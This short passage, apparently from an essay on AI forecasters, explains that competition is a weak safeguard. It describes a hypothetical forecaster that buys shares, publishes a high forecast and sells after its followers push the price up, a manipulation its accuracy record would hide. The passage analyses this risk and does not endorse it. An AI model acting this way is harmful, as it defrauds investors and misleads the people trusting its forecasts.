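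Competition is also a weak safeguard against a forecaster that invests on its own account. It could buy shares, publish a high forecast and sell once its followers had pushed up the price. The manipulation would not show in its record at first, because the price would have risen as it predicted.
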